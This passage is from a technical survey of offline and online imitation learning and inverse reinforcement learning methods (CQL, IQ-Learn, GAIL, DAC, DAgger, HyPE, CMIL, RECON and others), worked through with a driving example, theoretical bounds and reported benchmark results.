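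With only expert recordings, the sub-feasible set is very small. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic expert, every reward function in the set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. IRL then becomes much like BC, because it can't safely infer that the expert gave up an immediate reward for a later one.

In the sand example, even the original reward is excluded if only the expert's recordings are used, because staying in A might then lead to the sand every time, which would be better than moving and succeeding 80% of the time. The clumsy agent's recordings of staying in A rule this out. Diverse data can therefore help to identify a reward even when they add nothing to the coverage of the expert.

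Lazzati and colleagues add pessimism to deal with limited samples. Their first algorithm, IRLO, uses the estimated transition probabilities as if they were correct. The second, PIRLO, allows for every transition model within a certain distance of the estimate. It builds an inner and an outer set of rewards, and with high probability the true feasible set lies between them. A reward belongs to the inner set only if the expert's action, at its worst under these models, is at least as good as any alternative at its best. The outer set requires only that the expert's action at its best be at least as good as each alternative at its worst.

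This guarantee requires more data. PIRLO's bound on the number of diverse trajectories has an additional term that grows with the sixth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies that term by 64. The demonstrations must also include every state-action pair the expert uses at each step. If the expert uses a pair in 1% of runs, a 95% chance of including it takes about 300 demonstrations, so the method is a poor fit for small demonstration sets.

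Lazzati and colleagues applied PIRLO to recordings of ten people driving on a simulated highway, which they simplified to 80 states and three actions. They checked three rewards for each driver:

| Reward | In the inner set | In the outer set |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for the driver's own actions | 10 of 10 drivers | 10 of 10 |
| Negative for lane changes, a car ahead or an occupied right lane | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
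| The previous reward with its sign reversed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

PIRLO correctly rejected the reversed reward, but it confirmed only the reward that restates what the driver did. Even this result required removing some samples that violated the theory's assumptions. PIRLO could check rewards from other algorithms, but so far it works only in environments with a finite number of states.

### Conservative Q-learning

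Conservative Q-learning (CQL), by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, puts the caution in the Q-function. It is a method for data with known rewards. Ordinary Q-learning favors actions with high estimated values, including unrecorded actions whose values are high only by mistake. A common version of CQL counters this by minimizing

α · average of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ · average of [ Q(s, a) − target ]²

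Both averages are over recorded pairs (s, a). The target is the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. The first term lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state, especially the highest ones, and raises those of the recorded actions.

Under the softmax policy, the first bracket equals −log π(a | s), which is the BC loss. CQL is therefore Q-learning plus a behavior cloning loss on the whole dataset, weighted by α. If two actions have equal Q-values but 90% of the recordings in that state show the first, the penalty pushes the first action's Q-value up and the second's down, each with strength 0.4α.

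Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value does not exceed its true value in any recorded state, with high probability. Individual Q-values may still be too high. Unlike COMBO, CQL trains only on recorded states, and they note that the policy may still reach unfamiliar states when it acts. CQL therefore protects against unfamiliar actions in familiar states, but a car that has drifted out of its lane also faces unfamiliar states.

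The penalty also favors recorded actions regardless of their quality. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose.

### IQ-Learn: one function for reward and policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, also use a single Q-function, but without known rewards. The softmax formula turns Q into a policy, and the Bellman equation turns it into a reward:

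r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · average V(s′)

Maximum-entropy IRL normally alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy. IQ-Learn optimizes only Q, and Garg and colleagues prove that this problem has a single best solution when there are finitely many states and actions.

In its offline form, with a squared penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn minimizes

average of −log π(a | s) + c · average of [ Q(s, a) − γV(s′) ]²

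over the expert's transitions. The constant c sets how strongly the loss discourages large rewards. Garg and colleagues note that this is the CQL objective with all rewards set to zero. It is also BC with one addition, since the second term links the Q-values of successive states.

In offline tests, IQ-Learn strongly outperformed BC, ValueDICE and two other methods on three small control tasks. With one demonstration, it matched the expert on Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and came close on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart). IQ-Learn's near-expert MuJoCo scores come from its online version, so they don't show how well it learns from a fixed dataset.

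Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse in other environments. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain raise a more basic objection in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. They argue that a Q-function learned this way may not satisfy the Bellman equation, in which case the formula above gives the wrong reward.

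GLADIUS, the method of Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, requires that the reward of an action in each state is already known. It minimizes the BC loss together with the Bellman error for that action. A second network estimates the average value of the next state, so the method does not need a dynamics model. GLADIUS identifies the reward only in states the expert can reach. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain recommend BC to anyone who only wants to imitate the expert in an unchanged environment.

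### BiCQL-ML

*BiCQL-ML*, by Junsung Park, combines CQL with the maximum-likelihood objective of Offline ML-IRL. It alternates between learning a conservative Q-function for the current reward and updating the reward to make the expert's actions more likely. It needs neither a dynamics model nor a separate policy network during reward learning.

The reward affects the log-likelihood of the expert's actions only through Q. If the algorithm holds Q fixed while it updates the reward in the second step, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward is zero. Offline ML-IRL avoids this by accounting for the reward's effect on the policy's value.

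Park replaces the likelihood step with a regression that minimizes the average of

[ r(s, a) − ( Q(s, a) − γV(s′) ) ]²

The regression target is the reward that IQ-Learn would calculate from Q. It does not favor the expert. If α were zero and Q had fully adjusted to the current reward, the target would equal that reward and nothing would change, so everything the algorithm learns must come from the CQL penalty.

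For a finite problem solved exactly, we can calculate what the penalty does (this calculation is not in Park's paper). Each round changes the reward of a pair used in the regression by

α · [ 1 − π(a | s) / β(a | s) ]

where β(a | s) is the action's share of all recordings in that state. The reward stops changing when the policy chooses the action as often as the dataset does.

The paper's regression formula averages over all the offline data, but its algorithm listing uses only expert transitions. This difference matters less than it seems, because β comes from the whole dataset in both cases. If the expert steers left in 10 recordings of a state and weaker drivers steer right in 90, then in the exact calculation, both versions give a policy that steers left 10% of the time. The method would imitate the expert well only if most recordings in the expert's states came from the expert.

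Park proves that the algorithm converges to a unique solution, assuming that each round brings any two rewards closer together. This assumption fails for any reward function that can include an adjustable constant, as most neural networks can. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to the reward everywhere raises every Q-value by 100, and the value of every next state by the same amount. The CQL penalty stays the same because it depends only on differences between actions' Q-values. The regression target therefore rises by 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1, so the original and shifted rewards remain exactly 1 apart.

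In the experiments, Park compared BiCQL-ML with BC, ValueDICE and DAC, an online adversarial method, on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. He reports using 42 random seeds and gives learning curves but no table of scores:

| Expert trajectories | Reported result |
|---|---|
| 1 | BiCQL-ML best on three tasks, ValueDICE slightly ahead on HalfCheetah |
| 10 | BiCQL-ML better than or comparable to the others on all four, with ValueDICE close on HalfCheetah and Hopper |

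Park evaluated the learned rewards by training new policies on them with soft actor-critic, apparently in the real simulator, since he measures progress in environment steps. The results are encouraging and suggest that the rewards can guide an online learner, but they do not show that the method can produce a good policy from a fixed dataset, as offline imitation requires. Park also does not compare the method with CLARE or Offline ML-IRL, or specify how much data from weaker policies the algorithm received.

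### Working without a dynamics model

Methods that don't learn dynamics models have no ensemble of them to train, and their policies can't exploit a model's errors. They also need little code, since Kumar and colleagues add CQL to existing algorithms in fewer than 20 lines, and Garg and colleagues need about 15 for IQ-Learn.

The main loss from not using a dynamics model is synthetic experience. In the earlier example of one driver drifting toward a ditch and another steering back, a Q-function can connect the two recordings if they pass through the same state. If they pass through only similar states, the connection depends on the Q-network generalizing between them, whereas a dynamics model could simulate the missing steps and be used to train the policy on them.

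CLARE outperformed IQ-Learn in Yue and colleagues' tests, which suggests roughly how much performance is lost without a dynamics model. But IQ-Learn's offline loss also has no separate role for diverse data, so the lack of a model may explain only part of the difference.

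## Model-free imitation with online rollouts

IQ-Learn and conservative Q-learning avoid the errors of a learned dynamics model, but without a model the learner cannot practise in simulation. If it can act in the real environment, it can practise there instead. Methods that do this are model-free because they never learn to predict the next state.

The car that steers out of its lane with probability 0.01 at each step soon reaches the verge on the real road, so the learner's recordings include driving there, while the expert's do not. An algorithm that compares the two sets of recordings can give the verge a low reward. The car then tries different steering commands, and training makes the ones that bring it back to the lane more likely. Because the learner trains on the states it reaches, the distribution shift disappears. This approach also uses no model that could mispredict the effect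 of steering on the verge.

### GAIL step by step

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced GAIL, the best-known method of this kind. It trains a policy together with a discriminator, a network whose output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the real environment, and the algorithm records the state-action pairs.
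2. The discriminator takes a gradient step that increases the average of log D on the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) on the expert's pairs.
3. Each of the learner's pairs receives a surrogate reward of −log D(s, a), which is higher the more the pair resembles the expert's.
4. The policy takes one step of reinforcement learning on this reward, using an algorithm (TRPO) that limits how far the policy can change at once. The next round starts with fresh rollouts.

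For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ(s, a) / [ ρ(s, a) + ρᴱ(s, a) ]

where ρ and ρᴱ are the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. Over a 100-step drive, the car spends an average of 63 steps in the lane and 37 on the verge. The expert is always in the lane, so D is 0.63/1.63, or 0.39, for driving in the lane and 1 for anything on the verge. The surrogate rewards are 0.95 and 0.

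Steering back also earns 0, since the expert never does it, but every later step in the lane earns 0.95. The car should therefore return whenever at least two steps remain. Under MILO, a car with only four recordings of steering back should return only if more than 50 steps remain. This higher threshold is unnecessary under GAIL because the car has already tried the maneuver on the road.

When the policy matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere, so every state-action pair earns the same reward. The final discriminator is therefore useless for training another policy, unlike the rewards from Offline ML-IRL and CLARE.

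GAIL is a form of maximum-entropy IRL with a particular regularizer ψ. Ho and Ermon show that with a constant ψ, the learned policy would match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. With a finite set of demonstrations, the policy would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from them. With GAIL's regularizer, training instead minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a smoother measure of the difference between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures.

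### Results with about 200 expert pairs

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine tasks with datasets of different sizes. For the five tasks below, the smallest dataset had four demonstrations, each thinned to about 50 state-action pairs. The table compares GAIL's average returns from four demonstrations with those of behavior cloning (BC):

| Task | Expert | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
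| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| Walker | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Reacher | −4 | −11 | −67 |

GAIL matched the expert on Hopper and HalfCheetah, where BC learned almost nothing. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must touch a target, GAIL did worse than random actions, which score −43. The target moves between episodes, so four demonstrations may have been too few for the discriminator to learn what the expert's movements have in common. With 18 demonstrations, GAIL reached −8, still below BC's −5.

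The thinning exaggerates GAIL's advantage over BC. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses the same procedure and explains that it keeps only every twentieth step to make imitation harder, and that BC is competitive with GAIL when it has the full trajectories. As with MILO, much of GAIL's measured gain over BC depends on how the researchers made the expert data scarce.

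### DAC: learning from old rollouts

GAIL discards its rollouts after each policy update. DAC, by Kostrikov and colleagues, keeps its rollouts in a replay buffer and trains both the discriminator and the policy on samples from it. When it draws an old transition, DAC recalculates the reward with the latest discriminator.

The buffer mixes the behavior of many past policies, so the discriminator compares the expert with that mixture rather than with the current policy alone. In theory, each old pair should be weighted by its share of the current policy's behavior divided by its share of the buffer. These shares are hard to estimate, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that DAC worked well without the weights.

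The road example suggests why. Suppose the car has learned to return at once and now spends 1% of its time on the verge, but half the buffer comes from the old policy, which spent 37% of its time there. The verge then makes up 19% of the buffer. Driving in the lane earns 0.80 without weights and would earn 0.70 with correct ones. The verge earns 0 either way, so the reward still favours staying in the lane.

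DAC reduced the number of real steps by a factor of about 10 on average. With four demonstrations, it outperformed GAIL on every MuJoCo task when both had taken a million steps.

Kostrikov and colleagues also found a bias in GAIL's reward, −log D. The reward is never negative, so a learner can increase its return by making an episode last longer. Suppose the expert drives from A to B and then to its destination, while the learner goes back from B to A once before finishing. With the best discriminator, the reward is 0.69 for driving from A to B, 1.10 for the final stretch and 0 for turning back. At γ = 0.99, the direct route has a return of 1.78 and the detour 2.44, so the learner has an incentive to keep going back to A.

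In Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls, the same bias helps. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state-action pair, which gives a constant reward for staying upright. Without any demonstrations, the policy reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and outperformed BC. Part of GAIL's success on Hopper may therefore come from the form of its reward rather than from imitation.

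DAC corrects the bias by adding a state that the agent enters when an episode ends and learning a reward for that state too. DAC soon learned to make a simulated robot arm reach a block quickly, whereas a version without this correction failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

### DAgger: asking the expert

GAIL and DAC use a fixed set of demonstrations and must learn by trial and error how to return to the expert's behavior. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduces DAgger, which instead collects more labels from the expert. DAgger starts with a policy cloned from demonstrations. Each iteration runs the current policy, has the expert label each state the policy visits with the right action, adds these examples to the dataset, and trains a new policy on everything collected so far.

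In the driving example, the expert would label images taken on the verge with "steer left". The learner needs no reward or exploration, only supervised learning on the states it reaches.

Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost over H steps is at most uHε, where ε is the probability of an error in the learner's own states, rather than the expert's, and u is the most that one error can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The same linear bound applies to BC when a policy can always recover quickly. With H = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the bound is 1, compared with 100 under BC's quadratic bound. This advantage disappears if errors are irreversible.

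Ross et al. (2011) tested DAgger in a racing game on a track floating in space, with a person as the expert. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 labeled images each, or about 50 minutes of driving at five steering commands per second, the kart never fell off. Training on the same amount of purely expert driving brought no improvement, because most laps looked alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake.

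DAgger therefore needs far less practice than GAIL, but the expert has to remain available throughout training. A person may also find it hard to label individual images without feeling how the vehicle responds. Neither method is safe by default, since both can let the unfinished policy control the vehicle.

### What real practice costs

GAIL needs few demonstrations but many steps of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon ran 500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 25 million steps per task, on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant, and 75 million steps on Humanoid. A real robot acting 20 times a second would have to run nonstop for about 14 days to collect 25 million steps and 43 days to collect 75 million. Four full demonstrations at that speed would take a little over three minutes. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL used about as many steps as training the expert on the true reward, so the demonstrations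 replaced the reward function but did not reduce the interaction needed.

Many of these steps go wrong, especially at the start. A round of 50,000 steps contains 500 drives of 100 steps, and the car in the road example would leave its lane in about 317 of them. In a simulator, this wastes only computing time. On a real road, each departure could cause a crash, and a walking robot that falls may break and needs someone to stand it up again.

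In medicine, each rollout requires treating a patient. For a treatment with one decision a day for 100 days, 25 million steps would require 250,000 patients, the earliest of them treated by a nearly random policy. DAC's tenfold reduction in steps would still require 25,000 patients. Starting from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon suggest, would make the first rollouts less dangerous, but the learner would still have to make mistakes to learn from them.

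### Hybrid IRL: less exploration

Part of the waste comes from exploring states the expert never visits. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a tree of choices in which only one final branch carries a reward. With 20 two-way choices, there are about a million final branches, and a learner that ignores the demonstrations may have to try them all. It may have to repeat the search when the algorithm changes the reward.

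The search is unnecessary because the learner doesn't have to find the best policy for each temporary reward. It only has to do as well as the expert. Ren and colleagues prove that after T rounds

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ average gap to the expert + H · average regret of the rewards

The first term averages how far the learner's policies fall short of the expert under the rewards chosen in each round. The second term compares those rewards with the single reward that would have best separated the expert from the learner. If both terms shrink, the mixture of learned policies approaches the expert's return under the true reward.

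HyPE, a model-free algorithm, alternates between updating a discriminator and improving the policy with soft actor-critic. Each policy update uses both the learner's and the expert's transitions, all scored with the current reward. In the road example, the Q-function learns from the expert's transitions that being in the lane leads to high rewards. Once the car has steered back a few times, the algorithm can assign a high value to that action without first finding a whole good drive by chance. HyPE does not need an explicit penalty for uncertainty because real rollouts can correct a value that is too high.

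Ren and colleagues tested HyPE on Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker with 64 demonstrations. Since BC can match the expert with that much data, they made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the chosen action with a random one. HyPE approached the expert's return within a million steps, which would take about 14 hours at 20 steps a second. It learned faster than BC-regularized and standard IRL, and faster than FILTER, an earlier method that resets the learner to states from the demonstrations. Its advantage was larger on harder tasks. With only five demonstrations, HyPE still learned faster than the other model-free IRL methods.

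HyPE did less well in a large maze that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross. The earlier interactive methods all scored zero, and HyPE made some progress but stayed below BC. It overtook BC only when Ren and colleagues could place the robot directly in states from the demonstrations, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. The test used an entire D4RL dataset of about a million transitions as demonstrations, so the result is weak evidence about learning from a few demonstrations.

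### How many demonstrations IRL needs

A learner that practices in the environment still needs demonstrations. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study how quickly the error falls as the number of demonstrations n grows, for maximum-entropy IRL with a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the expert's trajectories, of the log ratio of the expert's probability of the trajectory to the learner's.

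They prove that the part of the divergence due to limited data falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, whereas earlier bounds for IRL fell only as 1/√n. Using 100 times as many demonstrations therefore cuts the new bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10. If the environment is deterministic and the d features can express the expert's reward, the average divergence is about d/(2n) for large n. With 10 features and 50 demonstrations, this is 0.1. At a divergence of 0.1, the learner's and the expert's probabilities of any event during a run, such as leaving the lane, differ by at most 0.22.

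The proof requires that the number of demonstrations exceed a threshold that depends on the problem, and that different feature weights lead to different behavior. The demonstrations do not have to cover every state. If no weighting of the features explains the expert's behavior, the learner approaches the best imitation the features allow.

The theorem's larger assumption is that the algorithm has enough access to the environment to find the exact optimal policy for any candidate reward. This could take millions of steps in a real environment, but the bound doesn't include them because n counts only demonstrations. Training in a learned dynamics model instead takes no steps in the real environment, but the theorem doesn't account for the model's errors.

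Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, in the deterministic case, no method can estimate the reward weights at a rate faster than 1/n. BC achieves the same rate when the expert's policy has a simple form with d features. IRL therefore needs fewer demonstrations only if the reward is simpler than the policy. This is plausible for driving, where a few preferences about speed, lane position and distance to other cars can produce complicated steering. The paper contains no experiments, so we don't know how many demonstrations this would save in practice.

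Their analysis is also relevant to Offline ML-IRL, which maximizes a surrogate for the log-likelihood. Even if the transition probabilities are known exactly, the two objectives differ on a finite sample when the environment is random, because lucky and unlucky transitions do not cancel exactly. With linear rewards, the likelihood can then have false optima, which the surrogate avoids. This is a computational reason to use the surrogate in Offline ML-IRL, in addition to the real transition probabilities being unknown.

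### Practising in a simulator first

A robot can also make its mistakes in a simulator. In *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use two small sets of demonstrations without rewards, one from a simulator and one from the robot's real environment. The learner first practises for a million steps in the simulator, with a reward for resembling the simulated expert. The researchers then fine-tune its policy on the real demonstrations by supervised learning, without any real-world practice. The method isn't model-free, because the learner also trains a latent world model in the simulator.

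They first tested transfer between two versions of a simulator, for example with a systematic error in the measured positions of objects. The table gives average success rates over seven tasks, such as opening a cabinet and stacking cubes. Every method first learned in the original simulator and then from demonstrations in the changed one:

| Method | Practised in the original simulator? | Success rate |
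|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | 73.9% |
| BC | No | 40.1% |
| IQ-MPC (also uses a world model) | Yes | 39.4% |
| SQIL (reward of 1 for expert pairs, 0 otherwise) | Yes | 29.1% |
| Diffusion policy | No | 28.9% |
| GAIL | Yes | 18.5% |

The success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of the best offline method, a relative improvement of 84.3%. In transfer to real robots, Wang and colleagues report a relative improvement in success rate of at least 113.3%.

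They attribute the gain to the wider range of states that the learner visits while practising. The table supports this only in part, since three other methods also used simulator practice and none did better than BC. The choice of reward and world model must also matter. Engineers write a simulator instead of fitting it to data, but it is still a dynamics model, and a policy can exploit its errors. The final stage is ordinary BC, so the policy faces distribution shift again if the real robot drifts into states that neither the simulator nor the real demonstrations covered.

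### Adapting after deployment

In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) present *RAIL*, a framework that lets the robot keep learning once it is in use. They argue that the robot can't explore safely and stably at that stage, and that reinforcement learning would also adapt too slowly.

RAIL starts offline with a few expert demonstrations and a larger dataset of unknown quality. A discriminator estimates the probability d that a state-action pair came from the expert, and BC weights the pair by d/(1 − d). A pair with d = 0.9 has a weight of 9, and one with d = 0.1 has a weight of 0.11. During deployment, RAIL treats the robot's experience as more data of unknown quality and updates the discriminator and policy in the same way, but only when it detects a distribution shift.

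Yoon and Seo report that RAIL was more robust and adapted better than the methods they compared it with in MuJoCo tasks with added noise. The approach avoids deliberate risks, but it can only reinforce actions that the robot happens to take. If a car on the verge never steered left, it would have no example of returning to the road to learn from, unless the offline data contained one. The discriminator must also score actions in states the expert never visited, where its estimates are least reliable.

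### Model bias against interaction cost

Real rollouts do not necessarily reduce the amount of data needed. MILO used a million recorded transitions per task, and HyPE took a million steps of its own. But HyPE, like other online learners, collects data where its policy goes, while MILO depends on existing recordings and failed on HalfCheetah when they came from a weaker policy. Online rollouts are the better choice when existing recordings are poor and failures do little harm, as in a game or a good simulator. A penalized model is preferable when failures are dangerous and the recordings cover the expert's behavior, even though more computation will not remove its errors.

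Ren and colleagues' second algorithm, HyPER, fits a dynamics model to real rollouts and demonstrations, then improves the policy inside that model. With 64 demonstrations, it performed about as well as HyPE while using 150,000 real steps instead of a million. In the maze, it beat BC without resets in the real environment. With five demonstrations, however, it did poorly while HyPE held up. Ren and colleagues suspect the model had too little data to be accurate. They suggest adding recordings of weaker policies or of other tasks, the kind of diverse data MILO uses.

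The number of real steps also grows with the number of tasks. A home robot that learns 20 kitchen tasks with HyPE, at a million steps each, would need 20 million real steps. The kitchen's physics is the same in every task, so a dynamics model learned for one task could be reused for the others.

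## CMIL and RECON: conservative models that also collect real data

An agent can also do most of its practice in a learned model and use a limited number of real steps to keep the model accurate. HyPER does this with compact measurements such as joint angles, while V-MAIL, CMIL and RECON use camera images.

### V-MAIL: GAIL inside a world model

GAIL needs new real rollouts for every policy update. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, replaced most of them with rollouts in a world model. Each round of their algorithm, V-MAIL, has four steps:

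1. The policy acts in the real environment for an episode, and the algorithm stores the images and actions.
2. The world model, which works in a latent space as DITTO's does, trains on these recordings and on the demonstrations.
3. The policy produces short rollouts in the model, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from the demonstrations.
4. The policy takes a gradient step toward behavior that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

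The algorithm repeats the last three steps many times before it returns to the real environment. The real rollouts train only the world model.

V-MAIL has no uncertainty penalty. Its bound on the return gap has the same weakness as DITTO's, since both include the model's largest error over all state-action pairs.

Rafailov and colleagues compared V-MAIL with image-based versions of DAC and SQIL on five tasks with image input. V-MAIL came close to the expert's performance on four of them. In a car-racing game with a new random track in every episode, it needed 10 demonstrations and about 200,000 real steps. DAC and SQIL learned faster at first on the two walking and running tasks, but their performance was unstable. On the fifth task, in which a robot hand rotates two balls in its palm, only V-MAIL made any progress.

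They also tested whether a model learned on some tasks can be reused for another. They trained V-MAIL on a simulated walker that had to stand or run, then gave it ten demonstrations of walking and no further steps in the simulator. Training only in the learned model, it reached 92.7% of the expert's return, compared with 26.8% for behavior cloning (BC) on the same demonstrations. In a similar test with a robot claw, the figures were 97.9% and 8.3%. Walking is an easy case for transfer, because its speed lies between standing and running and the model had probably seen similar movements. But the result supports the idea that a home robot could reuse one model for many kitchen tasks.

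### CMIL: subtracting disagreement from the imitation reward

Kolev, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models*, argue, like Ren and colleagues, that an imitator needs little exploration. They treat imitation as fine-tuning from existing data, and borrow the penalty from offline methods such as MOPO and MOReL. Their algorithm, CMIL, uses the reward

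r(s, a) = log p(s, a) − log(1 − p(s, a)) − α · disagreement(s, a)

Here p is the discriminator's estimated probability that a pair came from the expert, whereas D in the earlier description of GAIL was the probability that the pair came from the learner. Disagreement is the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions of the next latent state, and α is 10 in the experiments.

With an ideal discriminator, the first two terms equal the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency for a pair to the learner's frequency in the model. If the expert visits a pair twice as often as the learner does in the model, the reward is therefore log 2, or 0.69, before the penalty. A disagreement of 0.05 reduces the reward to 0.19, and a disagreement above 0.069 makes it negative. CMIL applies the penalty only to imagined rollouts because recorded transitions contain no model error.

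The penalty corresponds to the second term of a bound on the difference in return:

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 2R/(1 − γ) · TV(ρ̂, ρᴱ) + γR/(1 − γ)² · average model error on imagined visits

R is the largest reward, and ρ̂ is the learner's occupancy measure in the model. The second term is the simulation bound. Unlike V-MAIL's bound, it does not depend on errors in places the policy never visits in the model.

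Kolev and colleagues tested CMIL on two difficult manipulation tasks, using only images and 10–20 demonstrations. In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm had to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a light and open a cabinet, in that order. In the other task, a robot hand again had to rotate two balls. CMIL nearly matched the expert on both within 250,000 real steps, or about three and a half hours at 20 steps a second. V-MAIL and an image-based version of DAC also solved the kitchen task, but less reliably and with more steps. Only CMIL solved the ball task.

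These results come from three seeds and do not isolate the penalty's effect, because CMIL also starts from a cloned policy, keeps a BC loss during training and adds strong noise to the discriminator's inputs. Kolev and colleagues describe the noise as essential, while performance depended little on the exact size of the penalty. They report no test that removes only the penalty.

They also plot estimates of the bound's two terms beside the true gap in return. Because they rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1, the plot can show whether the curves decrease together but not whether the bound holds.

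### IQ-MPC: planning without a penalty

A learned model can also help while the agent is acting. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2024) introduces IQ-MPC, which combines a latent dynamics model with IQ-Learn's single Q-function. Before each action, IQ-MPC simulates many short action sequences, scores them with the reward implied by Q, and shifts its search toward the best ones. It then carries out only the first action of the resulting plan.

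IQ-MPC has no penalty and relies on real rollouts to correct the model. Li and colleagues justify the method with CMIL's bound. Training Q and the policy reduces the bound's first term, and training the model on new experience reduces the second.

With 100 demonstrations per task, they tested it on a simulated hand moved by muscles:

| Task | IQ-Learn | HyPE | IQ-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a key | 72% | 55% | 87% |
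| Hold an object | 0% | 13% | 96% |
| Twirl a pen | 0% | 0% | 73% |

It also reached expert level with 5 demonstrations of holding an object and 10 of a hopping task, though more slowly. Training became unstable with 5 hopping demonstrations. The demonstrations came from TD-MPC2, a planning algorithm that IQ-MPC closely resembles. This similarity may have made the expert easier to imitate than a person would be.

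### Using a model safely and improving it

CMIL's penalty discourages the agent from relying on the model's unreliable predictions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Conservatism* that this doesn't settle where the agent should collect real data. In CMIL, the same cautious policy collects the data. If the model is reliable in the lane and unreliable on the verge, the penalty keeps the car in the lane, and the new recordings show only driving in the lane. After 100,000 real steps, the model may still be unable to predict what steering does on the verge, which the agent needs to know as soon as a gust of wind pushes the car there.

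Their bound on the return gap has the same first term as CMIL's, but the second is

2γR/(1 − γ)² · average model error on real visits

The extra factor of 2 allows for negative rewards. The average changes because the simulation argument can compare the two environments using the policy's value function from either one. The real value function gives an average over visits in the model, while the model's value function gives an average over real visits.

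Suppose the wind pushes the car out of its lane with probability 0.01 at each step. The model's training data contains no example of this, so the model predicts that the car stays in the lane. On the verge, the model's error is 0.5. Drives simulated with the model never leave the lane, so their average error is 0.01. If the real car cannot get back, it spends an average of 37 of 100 steps on the verge, and the model's average error on real drives is 0.63 × 0.01 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.19.

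Both bounds are valid, and CMIL's is smaller here. But the new bound is more useful in practice because almost all of its 0.19 comes from the verge, which shows that new recordings would help there. CMIL's figure of 0.01 doesn't provide this information.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also consider a policy that starts in an unusual state, for example after a push. If the policy then visits some state-action pairs up to 100 times as often as in normal operation, the model's average error can be up to 100 times as large. If it visits pairs that never occur in normal operation, low error in normal operation doesn't bound the error after the push. The largest ratio between these visit frequencies is again the coverage coefficient, here for the states from which the agent has to recover.

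### How RECON explores

RECON, their algorithm, trains two policies in one world model. The main policy is CMIL's, with the same penalty for disagreement. The explorer collects data and receives a bonus for disagreement, but only where the main policy could recover:

main policy: discriminator score − 10 · U  
explorer: discriminator score + 10 · U · G

U is the ensemble's disagreement and G is the recoverability, between 0 and 1. To estimate G, RECON runs the main policy for five steps in the model, starting from the last state of an imagined explorer rollout. It takes the highest discriminator score from the last three steps and computes G from the difference between that score and the main policy's usual score. A score equal to the usual one gives 0.5, one 0.1 higher gives 0.88, and one 0.1 lower gives 0.12.

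With invented values for U and G, the driving example looks like this:

| Position | U | G | Main policy's penalty | Explorer's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| On the verge | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| In the ditch | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.006 |

The explorer seeks out the verge, which the main policy avoids. A bonus for disagreement alone would send it into the ditch.

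The two policies take turns within each real episode. RECON divides a 500-step episode into 15 parts and gives the explorer 10 consecutive steps at a random point in each, so the explorer takes 150 steps and the main policy takes 350. The main policy then has to continue from wherever the explorer left it, so the real data includes its attempts to recover. Adding noise to an expert's actions has a similar purpose, but RECON does not need the expert to be present. Once training ends, only the main policy controls the agent.

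RECON's weak point is that it estimates recoverability with the same model it is trying to repair. If the model wrongly predicts that the car can return from the ditch, the explorer goes there and the new data correct the mistake. But if it wrongly predicts that the car cannot return from the verge, the explorer gets almost no bonus for going there, and the mistake may persist. The theory of Chen, Wang and colleagues has a separate term for errors at states judged unrecoverable, which RECON does not try to reduce.

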